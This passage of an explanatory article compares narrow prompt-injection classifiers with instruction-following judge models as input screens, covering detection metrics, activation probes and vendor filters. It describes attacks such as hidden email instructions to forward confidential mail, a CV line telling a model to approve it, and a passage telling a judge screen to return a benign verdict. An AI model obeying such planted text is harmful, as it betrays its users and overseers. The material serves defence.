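# Narrow prompt-injection classifiers and instruction-following judge models as input screens

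## Prompt injection and the screens placed in front of a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The term dates from 2022. The problem has become more serious with the spread of agents, programs in which a model reads email, browses websites or runs code on someone's behalf. The security researcher Ariel Fogel told Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions. One of the usual defences is an input screen, which inspects text before the main model (the protected model) reads it, and passes, blocks or flags it.

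Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranked prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications for the third year running. It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean exploits reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent injection. That may be right, but the count would also be low if most attackers had not tried yet. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but rather weak evidence of how often attacks succeed.

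### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In a tool for recruiters, for example, the developer writes an instruction asking the model to score a CV against the job's requirements, and the software pastes each candidate's CV into the same prompt. The software then splits the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "approve" gets the same embedding whether the developer or the candidate wrote it.

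David C's 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate place for commands and predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

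Current models receive their input with role tags, which mark whether a passage comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. The model is supposed to treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

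Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role tags affect models' internal states. They wrapped identical web text in five different role tags and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to tell the roles apart. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening, where wording almost alone determined whether passages registered as reasoning. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags.

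That was a case study on one small model, but the same pattern appeared in attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but for a different class of attack, Ye and colleagues reworded the planted text to remove its imitative style while keeping its argument. Success fell from 61% to 10%, which is fair evidence that style is partly the cause.

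There is also a mathematical version of the point. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could recover the source of a piece of text, trusted or untrusted, from the numbers that represent it inside a model. If both sources are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV),

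where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector would mistake the source 5% of the time. For single tokens some overlap is certain, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. For the model's later internal states, where each token has already absorbed its context, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and do not derive it. So the result rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention in models of this design and leaves open how large the error is in practice. It also does not cover systems that enforce separation by construction, for instance by letting a program outside the model decide which tools it may use.

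Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, does not regard indirect prompt injection as a technical problem that can be solved once and set aside.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates the attacks by who carries them out and what they are for.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Suppose a shop's developer has told its chatbot to discuss only orders. A customer could then get it to write a sonnet by telling it that it is now a poet.

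In indirect prompt injection, a third-party attacker who never talks to the system plants instructions in material the model will read for its task, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter, who is the user, did not ask for this and may never see the line.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. For example, if a chatbot's maker has trained it not to swear, a user might ask it to play a foul-mouthed pirate.

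Sources define prompt injection differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer and prompt injection as an outsider working against the user, which leaves little room for direct prompt injection. The documentation for Meta's screen *Llama Prompt Guard 2* defines prompt injection more broadly, to include untrusted text from users as well as third parties. The difference affects how to read test results, because a collection of "attacks" may consist mostly of jailbreaks, and a good result on it is poor evidence that a screen catches instructions planted in email.

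The screen's task also depends on where the text comes from. Users are supposed to give a model instructions, so a screen on the user's prompt has to distinguish permitted instructions from forbidden ones. A CV shouldn't contain any instructions to a model. Ordinary email, however, is full of requests to its human reader, and a screen has to let those through.

### Where a screen sits, and what follows a flag

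An agent works in a loop. The model chooses a tool, software runs it, the result joins the prompt, and the model chooses again. Outside text can enter through the user's request, documents that the user attaches or the software retrieves, and tool results. A developer can place a screen at any of these points. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, check the user's input for attacks by the user and for instructions hidden in documents. They also check for hidden instructions when a tool responds.

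In an example from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a user asks an agent to read recent email and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message, apparently from a vendor, contains instructions hidden in white text to forward confidential mail to an outside address. The screen has to check the message after the mail tool fetches it and before the agent's model reads it. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, recommends running the tool, having a small model check the raw output, and passing the output to the agent's model only if the check finds no injection.

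After a screen flags text, the software can drop the text, stop the task or ask a person, depending on the product. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how its Gemini assistant filters out emails or files that contain malicious instructions and answers from the rest, or blocks the response if all of them contain such instructions. The user sees a notice when a defence has been applied. When Claude operates a computer through screenshots, it asks the user for confirmation before acting if an injection is suspected.

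Each response to a flag does some harm when the flag is wrong. Dropping a harmless email keeps its contents from the agent, and stopping the task loses the user's work. Asking a person is less safe than it sounds, because people get used to being asked. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Those prompts were routine requests that no screen had flagged, and people might well pay more attention to a rare warning. But if a screen raised many false alarms, its warnings would soon become routine too.

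### Recall, false alarms and the threshold between them

Many screens give each text a score and flag the text if its score is above a threshold, which whoever runs the screen picks. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the screen flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags. The table gives invented figures for a single screen tested on 100 attacks and 1,000 benign texts.

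| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Recall | Benign texts flagged (of 1,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 60% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 90% | 50 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 99% | 400 | 40% |

Only the screen's threshold changes from row to row. Its vendor could truthfully advertise 99% recall, but at that setting the screen would block two in every five benign texts. A program that flagged everything would reach 100% recall, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a recall figure without its false-positive rate.

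Even a 5% false-positive rate is high for an agent. If a task involves reading 40 harmless texts and the screen's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 87%; at a rate of 0.5%, it is about 18%. The rarer attacks are, the more false flags a reviewer must sort through to find each real one. Suppose one text in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million texts, the middle setting would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and about 50,000 harmless texts, or more than 500 for every attack caught.

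Lowering the threshold to catch the best attacks also increases false positives. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that got past the detectors they tested were not obviously harmful, especially out of context, and that flagging them would have significantly increased false positives.

Researchers often compare screens by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 100 attacks and 1,000 benign texts, there are 100,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means the attack scores higher in 95,000 of them if there are no ties.

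That average can hide what matters to a user, which is how many attacks a screen catches at a low false-positive rate. A screen that scores 95% of attacks above every benign text and the other 5% below them all has an AUROC of 0.95, and it can catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms. A screen that scores every attack above 95% of the benign texts and below the remaining 5% has the same AUROC, but it catches no attacks at any false-positive rate under 5%.

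### Static and adaptive attacks

All these figures depend on which attacks the tester uses. A static test runs a fixed collection of attacks, usually ones that worked against some earlier system. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that rearrange the prompt, one by marking off the text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Across the 12 defences they studied, adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most, although the original reports for most of the defences gave rates near zero.

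Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so their success rates don't predict how a casual attacker would do. Attacks described as "adaptive" also vary widely in effort. Anthropic's own adaptive attacker combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. It succeeded 8.0% of the time against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working in a browser, and 1.4% of the time after Anthropic added its improved safeguards, including screens. Anthropic still calls a rate of about 1% a meaningful risk.

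### Two kinds of screen

The simplest screen is a list of forbidden phrases. David C advises caution with this approach because an attacker can rephrase in endless ways. The screens covered here use a trained model to detect attacks that nobody has listed.

A narrow classifier is a model trained only to label text as attack or benign. The best-known example is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which labels a piece of text "benign" or "malicious" and needs no prompt to explain the task. It is tiny by current standards, with versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers set during training).

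A judge model is a general instruction-following language model prompted to decide whether a text is an attack. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model in Anthropic's guide, is used this way. A developer can change what the judge screens for by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model. But the judge, like the model it protects, receives its instructions and the suspect text in one stream, so an attacker can write instructions to the judge too. NIST cautions that detectors built from prompted or fine-tuned language models are themselves vulnerable to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

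A narrow classifier has no instructions for an attacker to override, but an attacker can still look for wording that the classifier scores as benign and the protected model follows. The choice between a classifier and an instruction-following judge model depends on which catches more attacks at a false-positive rate users will tolerate, how much each costs to run, and whether a screen that follows no instructions is any harder to beat.

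## How a narrow classifier and a judge model reach a verdict

Suppose a user asks an assistant only to summarize their inbox, and the assistant's mail tool fetches this email: "Please ignore my last message. The meeting has moved to Thursday, so could you send Priya the agenda?" The email is harmless, but it contains the word "ignore" and a request, so a screen could easily mistake it for a prompt injection.

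### From text to score in a narrow classifier

A tokeniser first splits the email into tokens and adds a marker at the front. An encoder then turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the lists over a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens, so the list for "ignore" can reflect that its object is a colleague's message. Most of the classifiers covered here use encoders from the BERT family, which process the whole text at once and generate no words.

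A small final layer takes the list at the front marker and computes two numbers, one for "benign" and one for "attack". Say they are 2.0 and −1.0. The softmax function turns them into shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to each number and dividing by the total:

attack score = e^(−1.0) / (e^(2.0) + e^(−1.0)) = 0.368 / (7.389 + 0.368) = 0.047

The software compares this score with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the email passes.

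The score depends only on the gap between the two outputs. Here the gap is 3, and 1 / (1 + e^3) gives the same score, 0.047. A developer can therefore set the threshold on the gap itself. The code for NeuralTrust's *prompt-guard-oss-small*, another small detector, computes the gap and loads a stored threshold for it. It also applies softmax to get an attack probability. Other software picks the label with the larger output, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on the score. The toolkit that Mozilla.ai documents in *Prompt Guard 2* does this and also reports the attack score.

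Training sets the parameters of the encoder and the final layer using labelled examples. For each example, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the share the model gives to the correct label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The loss is about 0.05 if the correct label for the email is "benign", but the same two outputs for an attack would give a loss of about 3.05 and a much larger adjustment.

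The score depends on the mix of examples in training, so a score of 0.047 doesn't mean that the email has a 4.7% chance of being an attack. Attacks are usually far more common in training data than in inboxes. PIGuard, a classifier described below, was trained on roughly one injection for every four benign texts.

### Prompt Guard, from three labels to two

Meta built the first Prompt Guard from mDeBERTa-v3-base, Microsoft's open-source multilingual encoder. According to Meta's model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the model has the 86 million parameters given in its name plus another 192 million for vocabulary embeddings. Meta still considered it small enough to run without a graphics processor.

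The training data combined public datasets of ordinary web text, legitimate prompts and instructions for language models, and known injections and jailbreaks. Meta added synthetic injections and attacks from its own testing of earlier versions. The legitimate prompts matter because a classifier whose only examples of instructions were attacks might learn to flag every instruction.

This first version had three labels. "Jailbreak" meant an explicit attempt to override a model's instructions or training. "Injection" meant an out-of-place command addressed to a model, such as a line on a web page asking it to recommend one product over all others. Everything else was "benign". Meta suggested filtering third-party text for both jailbreaks and injections, but users' messages for jailbreaks only, since users need some freedom in what they ask for. A developer could filter for both by adding the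 two probabilities, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) did when comparing fifteen detectors.

Version 2 has only two labels, "benign" and "malicious". Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if the attempt is harmless or unlikely to work. Meta dropped the injection label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". The request to send Priya the agenda, for example, is a command, and only context shows that it is meant for a person.

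Under the narrower definition, though, the line asking a model to recommend one product is no longer clearly something the classifier should catch, because it doesn't explicitly override anything. A shopping assistant that obeyed it would still have fallen for an indirect prompt injection. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), Meta's paper on the larger system that includes Prompt Guard 2, calls the classifier a "universal jailbreak detector", which seems more accurate than its reputation as a general injection filter.

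Meta also changed the training objective. Cross-entropy depends only on the gap between the outputs, so outputs of 12 and 9 give the same loss as 2 and −1. A quantity called energy tells them apart. If b is the benign output and a is the attack output, the usual definition is

energy = −ln(e^b + e^a),

which is about −2.05 for the first email's outputs of 2 and −1, and about −12.05 for 12 and 9. Meta's new loss adds a penalty to cross-entropy when a benign training text has a large negative energy. Without some restraint of this kind, training can keep reducing the loss on benign examples by pushing their benign outputs ever higher. That may fit the particular texts in the training set without helping on unfamiliar ones.

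Recall rose from 21.2% to 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate on a private test of jailbreaks. In the model card, Meta attributes this gain to the new loss, but it expanded the training data at the same time, and the card has no comparison that separates the effects of the two changes.

Meta also modified the tokeniser in version 2 to resist attacks that insert spaces into a familiar phrase. The spaces break the phrase into fragments, so the encoder receives tokens that were rare in the attacks it was trained on. The smaller version 2 model is weaker outside English because no multilingual version of its base encoder exists.

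Both versions take at most 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred English words. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Liu took the highest segment score as the score for the whole text. Each segment is another chance of a false alarm, so the screen is more likely to flag a long harmless report than a short one. An attack can also be split across two segments. Overlapping segments reduce that problem, and Sheltron, a 2026 detector, uses them.

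Some software instead cuts the text off at the limit. NeuralTrust's published code does this, and Liu ran the ProtectAI and PIGuard classifiers this way. Any attack past the limit then never reaches the classifier, but the protected model may still receive the whole document.

### Trigger words and PIGuard's training

ProtectAI's classifier and PIGuard both start from DeBERTa-v3-base, the English relative of Prompt Guard's encoder, and differ mainly in training. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, gave the second version of ProtectAI's classifier a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. The classifier labelled the question an injection, with most of the attention weight on the word "ignore".

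Attention weights are only a rough guide to what drives a model's output, but the explanation is plausible. "Ignore" is common in attacks and fairly rare in harmless training text, so a classifier can do well in training by learning to treat the word as a sign of an attack. That shortcut fails on text like the email about Priya's agenda.

Li and Liu released a classifier called InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard. Liu found that both versions return identical scores. They assembled 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Some formats that attackers use, such as spreadsheets in plain text, were scarce, so they had GPT-4o-mini write more injections in 17 formats. The added injections helped the classifier catch attacks but made the trigger-word problem worse.

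To fix this, they first fed every token in the vocabulary to the trained classifier, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged had become a trigger by itself. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of those tokens, added the texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. On harmless sentences full of trigger words, accuracy rose from 64% to 87%. It reached only 68% when they instead continued training the existing classifier on the new data, perhaps because that classifier had already learned the shortcut.

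The check can find only words that trigger the classifier on their own. A harmless phrase or file format can also resemble an attack without containing any such word.

The sizes below are the totals in Liu's comparison, which include the embeddings. All five detectors have a 512-token limit.

| Detector | Base encoder | Total parameters | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | mDeBERTa-v3-base | 279 million | benign, injection, jailbreak |
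| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | mDeBERTa-base | 279 million | benign, malicious |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | DeBERTa-xsmall | 71 million | benign, malicious |
| ProtectAI v2 | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | benign, injection |
| PIGuard | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | benign, injection |

### The same email in front of a judge

A judge model needs a prompt that explains the task, and Liu's paper gives one in full. Its system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, describes the model's job as auditing data returned by tools, which should be passive information. The judge must answer with one word, "Yes" if the data contains an attempt to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for and "No" otherwise, including when the data contains ordinary requests between people.

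A second message contains the user's request, the name of the tool and up to 6,000 characters of the tool's output. In the example, the judge would receive the request to summarize the inbox, followed by the email about the meeting. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens.

The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most of the probability should be on "Yes" and "No", with a little on other words. Liu adds up the variants of each word, such as "yes" in lower case, and computes

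attack score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.92, the score is 0.06 / 0.98, or 0.061. A developer can set a threshold on this score, as with a classifier. A language model gets its probabilities by applying softmax to one output number per token in its vocabulary, so comparing only "Yes" with "No" is the same as applying softmax to those two outputs, much as a narrow classifier does. The meaning of the two outputs depends on the prompt in a judge, whereas training on labelled attacks has fixed it in a narrow classifier.

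Many developers let the judge write out a verdict instead, and have software look for a particular word or field in the reply. This works with providers that don't reveal token probabilities, and the judge can reason in writing before it answers. However, the developer gets a yes or no with no threshold to adjust, unless the prompt also asks for a number. The reply may also not follow the requested format, so the software needs a rule for that case. Mozilla.ai's *Azure Prompt Shields* documents a connector to Microsoft's filter. If the connector can't parse the filter's response, it takes the cautious option and treats the text as an attack.

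### What each can take into account

The user's request is the most useful input a judge model can have. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) gives the example of an instruction to find important emails and forward them to an outside address. This may be an ordinary task when the user asks for it, but it is an attack when it appears in a stranger's email. A judge can distinguish these cases if it is given both the user's request and the source of the instruction.

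Prompt Guard receives only the text, so it gives an instruction the same score wherever it came from. A developer can partly make up for this by using a lower threshold for third-party text than for users' messages. But the classifier still has no information about whether the user asked for the action in the instruction, such as forwarding an email.

This limit comes from how developers have trained most classifiers, not from the design. Sheltron accepts extra tokens that state a text's role and source, and naming the correct source reduced its false alarms in Liu's tests. Liu also gave it the user's request, a use its documentation doesn't describe. False alarms then rose sharply, probably because the model had not learned to use one.

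A developer can also describe exceptions in a judge's prompt, for example that the company's support tickets often quote attack messages. To handle the same exception with a classifier, the developer would have to collect examples and train it further. Meta recommends this further training for each application, since the same text can be benign in one and malicious in another.

A classifier can learn from far more examples than would normally fit in a prompt. PIGuard's training set had more than 75,000 texts. Training on examples can also teach a classifier patterns that nobody knows how to describe, including what one company's harmless traffic usually looks like. A judge has only its general training and its prompt to work from.

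The wording of the question can therefore cause a judge to miss some attacks. Liu's prompt asked about actions and tasks that the user had not requested. At a 1% false-positive rate, one of the two judges caught 61% of one group of attacks involving code and 69% of another, but only 1% of attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the prompt's wording. Still, developers should probably list the kinds of harm to look for in the prompt rather than rely on the model to infer them.

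### Language models trained as detectors

Some detectors combine features of the two designs. Prismor, which Liu tested, is a generative language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify prompts. It still takes its input in a chat format and produces its verdict as a language model would. Other detectors start from Qwen3, a family of generative language models, but output only a score. Whether a screen built on a language model follows instructions therefore depends on how much of that ability survives fine-tuning and on whether the screen can output anything other than a label.

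Fine-tuning can also prepare a detector for attackers who adapt. Liu describes DataSentinel as a language model fine-tuned in a minimax game, where training involves finding attacks that defeat the detector and improving the detector against them. AlignSentinel uses a trained component to separate instructions that fit the user's task from those that don't, based on features of a model's attention. This addresses the same problem as giving a judge the user's request.

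Meta's LlamaFirewall uses a classifier and a language model at different points. The classifier, Prompt Guard 2, scans incoming text. A second scanner, Agent Alignment Checks, uses the language model to examine the agent's reasoning for signs that an injection has changed its goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe this scanner as experimental but report that it prevents indirect injections better than earlier proposals in general scenarios. It is not an input screen, because it runs after the agent has read the suspect text. However, it can detect that an agent summarising an inbox has started planning a bank transfer, even if the email that caused this looked harmless.

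LlamaFirewall also lets developers add their own scanners, either as text-matching patterns or as prompts for a language model. A scanner that prompts a language model is a judge in the sense used here.

### Probes that read internal states

An activation probe, like the one Ye and colleagues used to study role tags, can also serve as a screen. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built one called TaskTracker. They argue that it is too hard to define an instruction, or a malicious instruction, so TaskTracker looks for a change in what the model appears to treat as its task.

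The method runs the model twice without generating any text. The first run contains only the user's task, and the second contains the task and the external text. Both use a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. At the last token of each run, TaskTracker records the activations, which are the numbers inside the model at a given layer. It then subtracts one set from the other:

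change = activations(task + external text) − activations(task).

In the simpler version, a logistic regression turns this change into a score. It multiplies each number in the change by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and computes 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the same function that turned the gap of −3 between attack and benign outputs into 0.047. The other version uses a small network trained to place the two sets of activations close together when the external text is clean and far apart when it contains a planted task. The distance between them is the score.

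Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probes on paragraphs from a question-answering dataset, with and without a planted task. They deliberately used jailbreaks and malicious instructions only for testing. The linear probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at their best layers on all six models, which supports the idea that they respond to the presence of a second task more than to the vocabulary of attacks.

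Two further experiments tested what a probe can detect beyond the text itself. In the first, the same questions appeared either as commands to the model or as a natural part of a paragraph. In one small model, probes separated the two cases poorly at early layers, with an AUROC of about 0.6, but reached about 0.99 at middle and later layers. A good text classifier might also be able to separate them.

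In the second experiment, the model had to summarise conversations between people and a chatbot, which are naturally full of instructions. As the researchers told the model more emphatically to ignore those instructions, the average distance fell from 1.15 to 1.03 and then to 0.54, about the same as for clean text. A classifier that saw only the conversation would give the same score all three times. A judge's prompt could include the warning, but the judge would still have to predict how the protected model would respond to it.

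Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest from this that a probe may reflect which instructions a model is likely to carry out. That is less certain given another of their results, in which distances were similar whether or not the model obeyed the planted task. The probe seems to respond to the model having detected an instruction, which is useful for a screen but will also flag attacks that would have failed. Abdelnabi and colleagues also say it remains unclear what the activations capture.

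They also tried reading the model's written answer to the template, but it was a worse guide than the activations because the model often described its task in generic terms or made up instructions.

A probe needs access to a model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. They could run a smaller open model as a stand-in, as Abdelnabi and colleagues propose, but the probe would then measure how the stand-in reacts, not the hosted model. Attackers may also be able to evade a probe, since long planted texts tended to produce smaller distances than short commands. The researchers wrote two attacks to disguise the change of task, and both failed, but two attempts are a weak test. The probe doesn't follow instructions, but the model whose states it reads does, and that model must process the attacker's text before the probe can reach a verdict.

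### What vendors disclose about commercial filters

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is the best documented of the large commercial filters. Microsoft (2025) calls it a "probabilistic classifier-based approach" and says that it trained the classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. In a company article, *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* (2024), Ho calls it a fine-tuned model. Prompt Shields may use more than one model, since Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* introduced a new one for indirect attacks alongside the jailbreak detector Microsoft had released the previous November. These accounts suggest narrow classifiers, but they do not specify the base model, its size or the training data.

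Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation lists four classes of user attack that the filter looks for: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations placed inside a message, role-play, and encoded text. For documents, it adds commands with aims such as fraud, spreading malware, or gathering information. This definition is broader than Prompt Guard 2's because a planted command can count as an attack even if it doesn't try to override earlier instructions. Microsoft trained and tested the filter in eight languages.

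Prompt Shields returns a yes or no, without a score, for the user's prompt and for each document, so customers can't choose the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. It probably computes a score internally, because Abdelnabi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, reported an AUROC for it, and yes-or-no answers alone give only a crude AUROC.

It is less clear how Spotlighting, which Microsoft now offers as part of Prompt Shields, contributes to a verdict. Spotlighting changes untrusted text before the protected model reads it, for example by putting a special character between the words, so that the model can recognise the text as data. In a 2025 account, Microsoft classes Spotlighting as prevention and Prompt Shields as detection. Yet its announcement of the combined feature includes a sample response that quotes the suspicious sentence, rates its risk and gives a written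 reason. A classifier with two outputs can't write a reason, so software may have attached a stock message, or a language model may have written it. Microsoft doesn't specify which in the announcement.

Lakera Guard is harder to categorize. Li and Liu describe it as a closed commercial product with undisclosed training, and group it with the classifiers in their comparison. Their grouping is an outside judgement that test results alone could not confirm, since a judge model behind the same interface could return the same kind of verdict.

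The same difficulty applies to Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google Model Armor, which also run on their vendors' servers. A customer who wants to know whether one of these filters could follow instructions in an email needs the vendor to disclose what kind of model it uses.

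## Theory: does a screen that follows no instructions escape injection?

A narrow classifier can output only a score, so an email can't instruct it to do anything else. That doesn't make it secure, because an attacker needs only a low score from it.

### What the attacker needs

Let x be the text the attacker controls, s(x) the score the screen gives it, and t the threshold. An attack succeeds if

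s(x) < t, and the protected model still obeys x.

To get past either a classifier or a judge, an attacker needs a text that scores low and still works as an injection. Entrants in a public contest on email attacks had to meet the same two conditions.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, write the two parts as a single quantity that a computer can try to reduce:

total loss = L_screen(x) + α × L_model(x).

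L_screen is small when the screen's output is close to a clean verdict. L_model is small when the protected model's output is close to what the attacker wants, and α sets the weight of L_model in the total. An attacker who has both models' parameters can search directly for wording that lowers the total. Other attackers have to try different wordings and observe the results.

The two parts often conflict, because the wording that makes a model obey is also what a screen looks for. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) used a language model to reword 91 injections as ordinary prose and kept the version of each that the classifier scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 59% of the originals and 99% of the reworded texts. But a small protected model obeyed only 15% of the reworded texts, down from 38% of the originals, because the milder wording also weakened the instruction.

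About 15% of the reworded attacks met both parts of the condition, compared with 23% of attacks that had not been reworded in a larger set with the same mix. The samples are small, but there is no sign that rewording everything helped the attacker overall. An attacker would presumably do better by rewording only the texts the screen had caught, or by searching for wording that met both parts at once.

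### Injection and evasion

An attacker can get a low score in two ways. In evasion, the screen carries out its task but gets the answer wrong because the attack resembles harmless text. In judge injection, the text interferes with the task, for example by instructing the judge to return a benign verdict. A judge is vulnerable to this because it reads its own instructions and the suspect text together.

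Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between adversarial examples and prompt injection. An adversarial example makes a spam filter choose the wrong label, but the filter is still sorting spam. An injection can give a model a different task. A narrow classifier has one task, fixed by training, and nothing in an email can replace it, so it escapes injection in the strict sense. It can still be evaded, and Liu and colleagues describe adversarial examples adapted to a particular detector as notoriously hard to detect.

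Biswas tested the difference directly by comparing two classifiers with a judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Biswas added the same short passage to about 210 attacks. The passage claimed that the content was safe and told the screen which verdict to give.

| Screen | Average attack score, before and after | Attacks missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.049 → 0.017 | 71% → 81% |
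| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.029 → 0.353 | 56% → 4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.176 → 0.666 | 68% → 19% |

With the passage added, the judge missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed. Neither classifier missed any attack it had previously caught. This is good evidence that instruction-following gives an attacker an additional way to attack the screen. The effect on the judge was modest, but Biswas used one fixed passage and did not try to improve it. Researchers have also reported injections of judges in real software.

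Biswas attributes the classifiers' improvement to the commanding vocabulary of the added passage, which resembles the attacks in their training data. The improvement isn't evidence that they recognised an attempt at manipulation. An attacker facing a classifier would leave the passage out.

No published measurement appears to test whether a claim of safety alone changes a classifier's score, and the passage in this test combined such a claim with an instruction. The claim alone might well have an effect. Reassuring phrases could lower the score if they were common in the classifier's harmless training texts, or raise it if attackers had often used them. A lower score would count as evasion, because the classifier would be responding to familiar wording and not accepting an assurance.

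A fair test would need a control, because almost any added text can change a classifier's score. In another experiment, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of filler. ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 when the filler was a coherent, harmless document and 0.600 when it was neutral padding.

### Lakera's case for a separate classifier

Lakera states the case against judge models most strongly, but it sells a prompt-injection filter and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main argument is that a judge is a language model, so it has the same weakness as the model it protects. An attacker can influence both with the same kind of text, and there is no firm boundary between them.

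Lakera adds that a deceived judge returns an ordinary "safe" verdict, so the logs look normal and nobody notices until data leaks or an agent does something unintended. Small changes in wording can also reverse a judge's decision, and each check adds the delay and cost of another language model call. Lakera accepts that judges are useful for offline evaluation, where nobody is attacking them, and for enforcing an application's own rules after a separate filter has run.

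Lakera says the prompt defence in Lakera Guard consists of purpose-built classifiers and is deliberately not based on a large language model. It argues that because these classifiers don't follow instructions, the defence "cannot be prompt injected in the same way". Outside researchers could not establish what kind of model Lakera Guard uses.

That claim is right, and Biswas's test supports it, but its last four words limit it so that it doesn't cover evasion. Some of Lakera's other arguments apply to classifiers too. When the three classifiers in Biswas's study missed an attack, they gave it an average score of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, depending on the type of attack. An operator looking at the logs would have seen a confident benign verdict and had little reason to suspect a miss.

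Lakera also says that a classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same text the same score. This makes a screen easier to test and audit, but a developer can get nearly the same consistency from a judge by reading its token probabilities instead of letting it write a reply. Consistency also helps attackers, because a text that gets through once will get through again until somebody changes the screen. Lakera's article makes an argument about design and gives no test results for its own filter, so it isn't evidence that the product catches more attacks.

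### Telling a legitimate instruction from an attack

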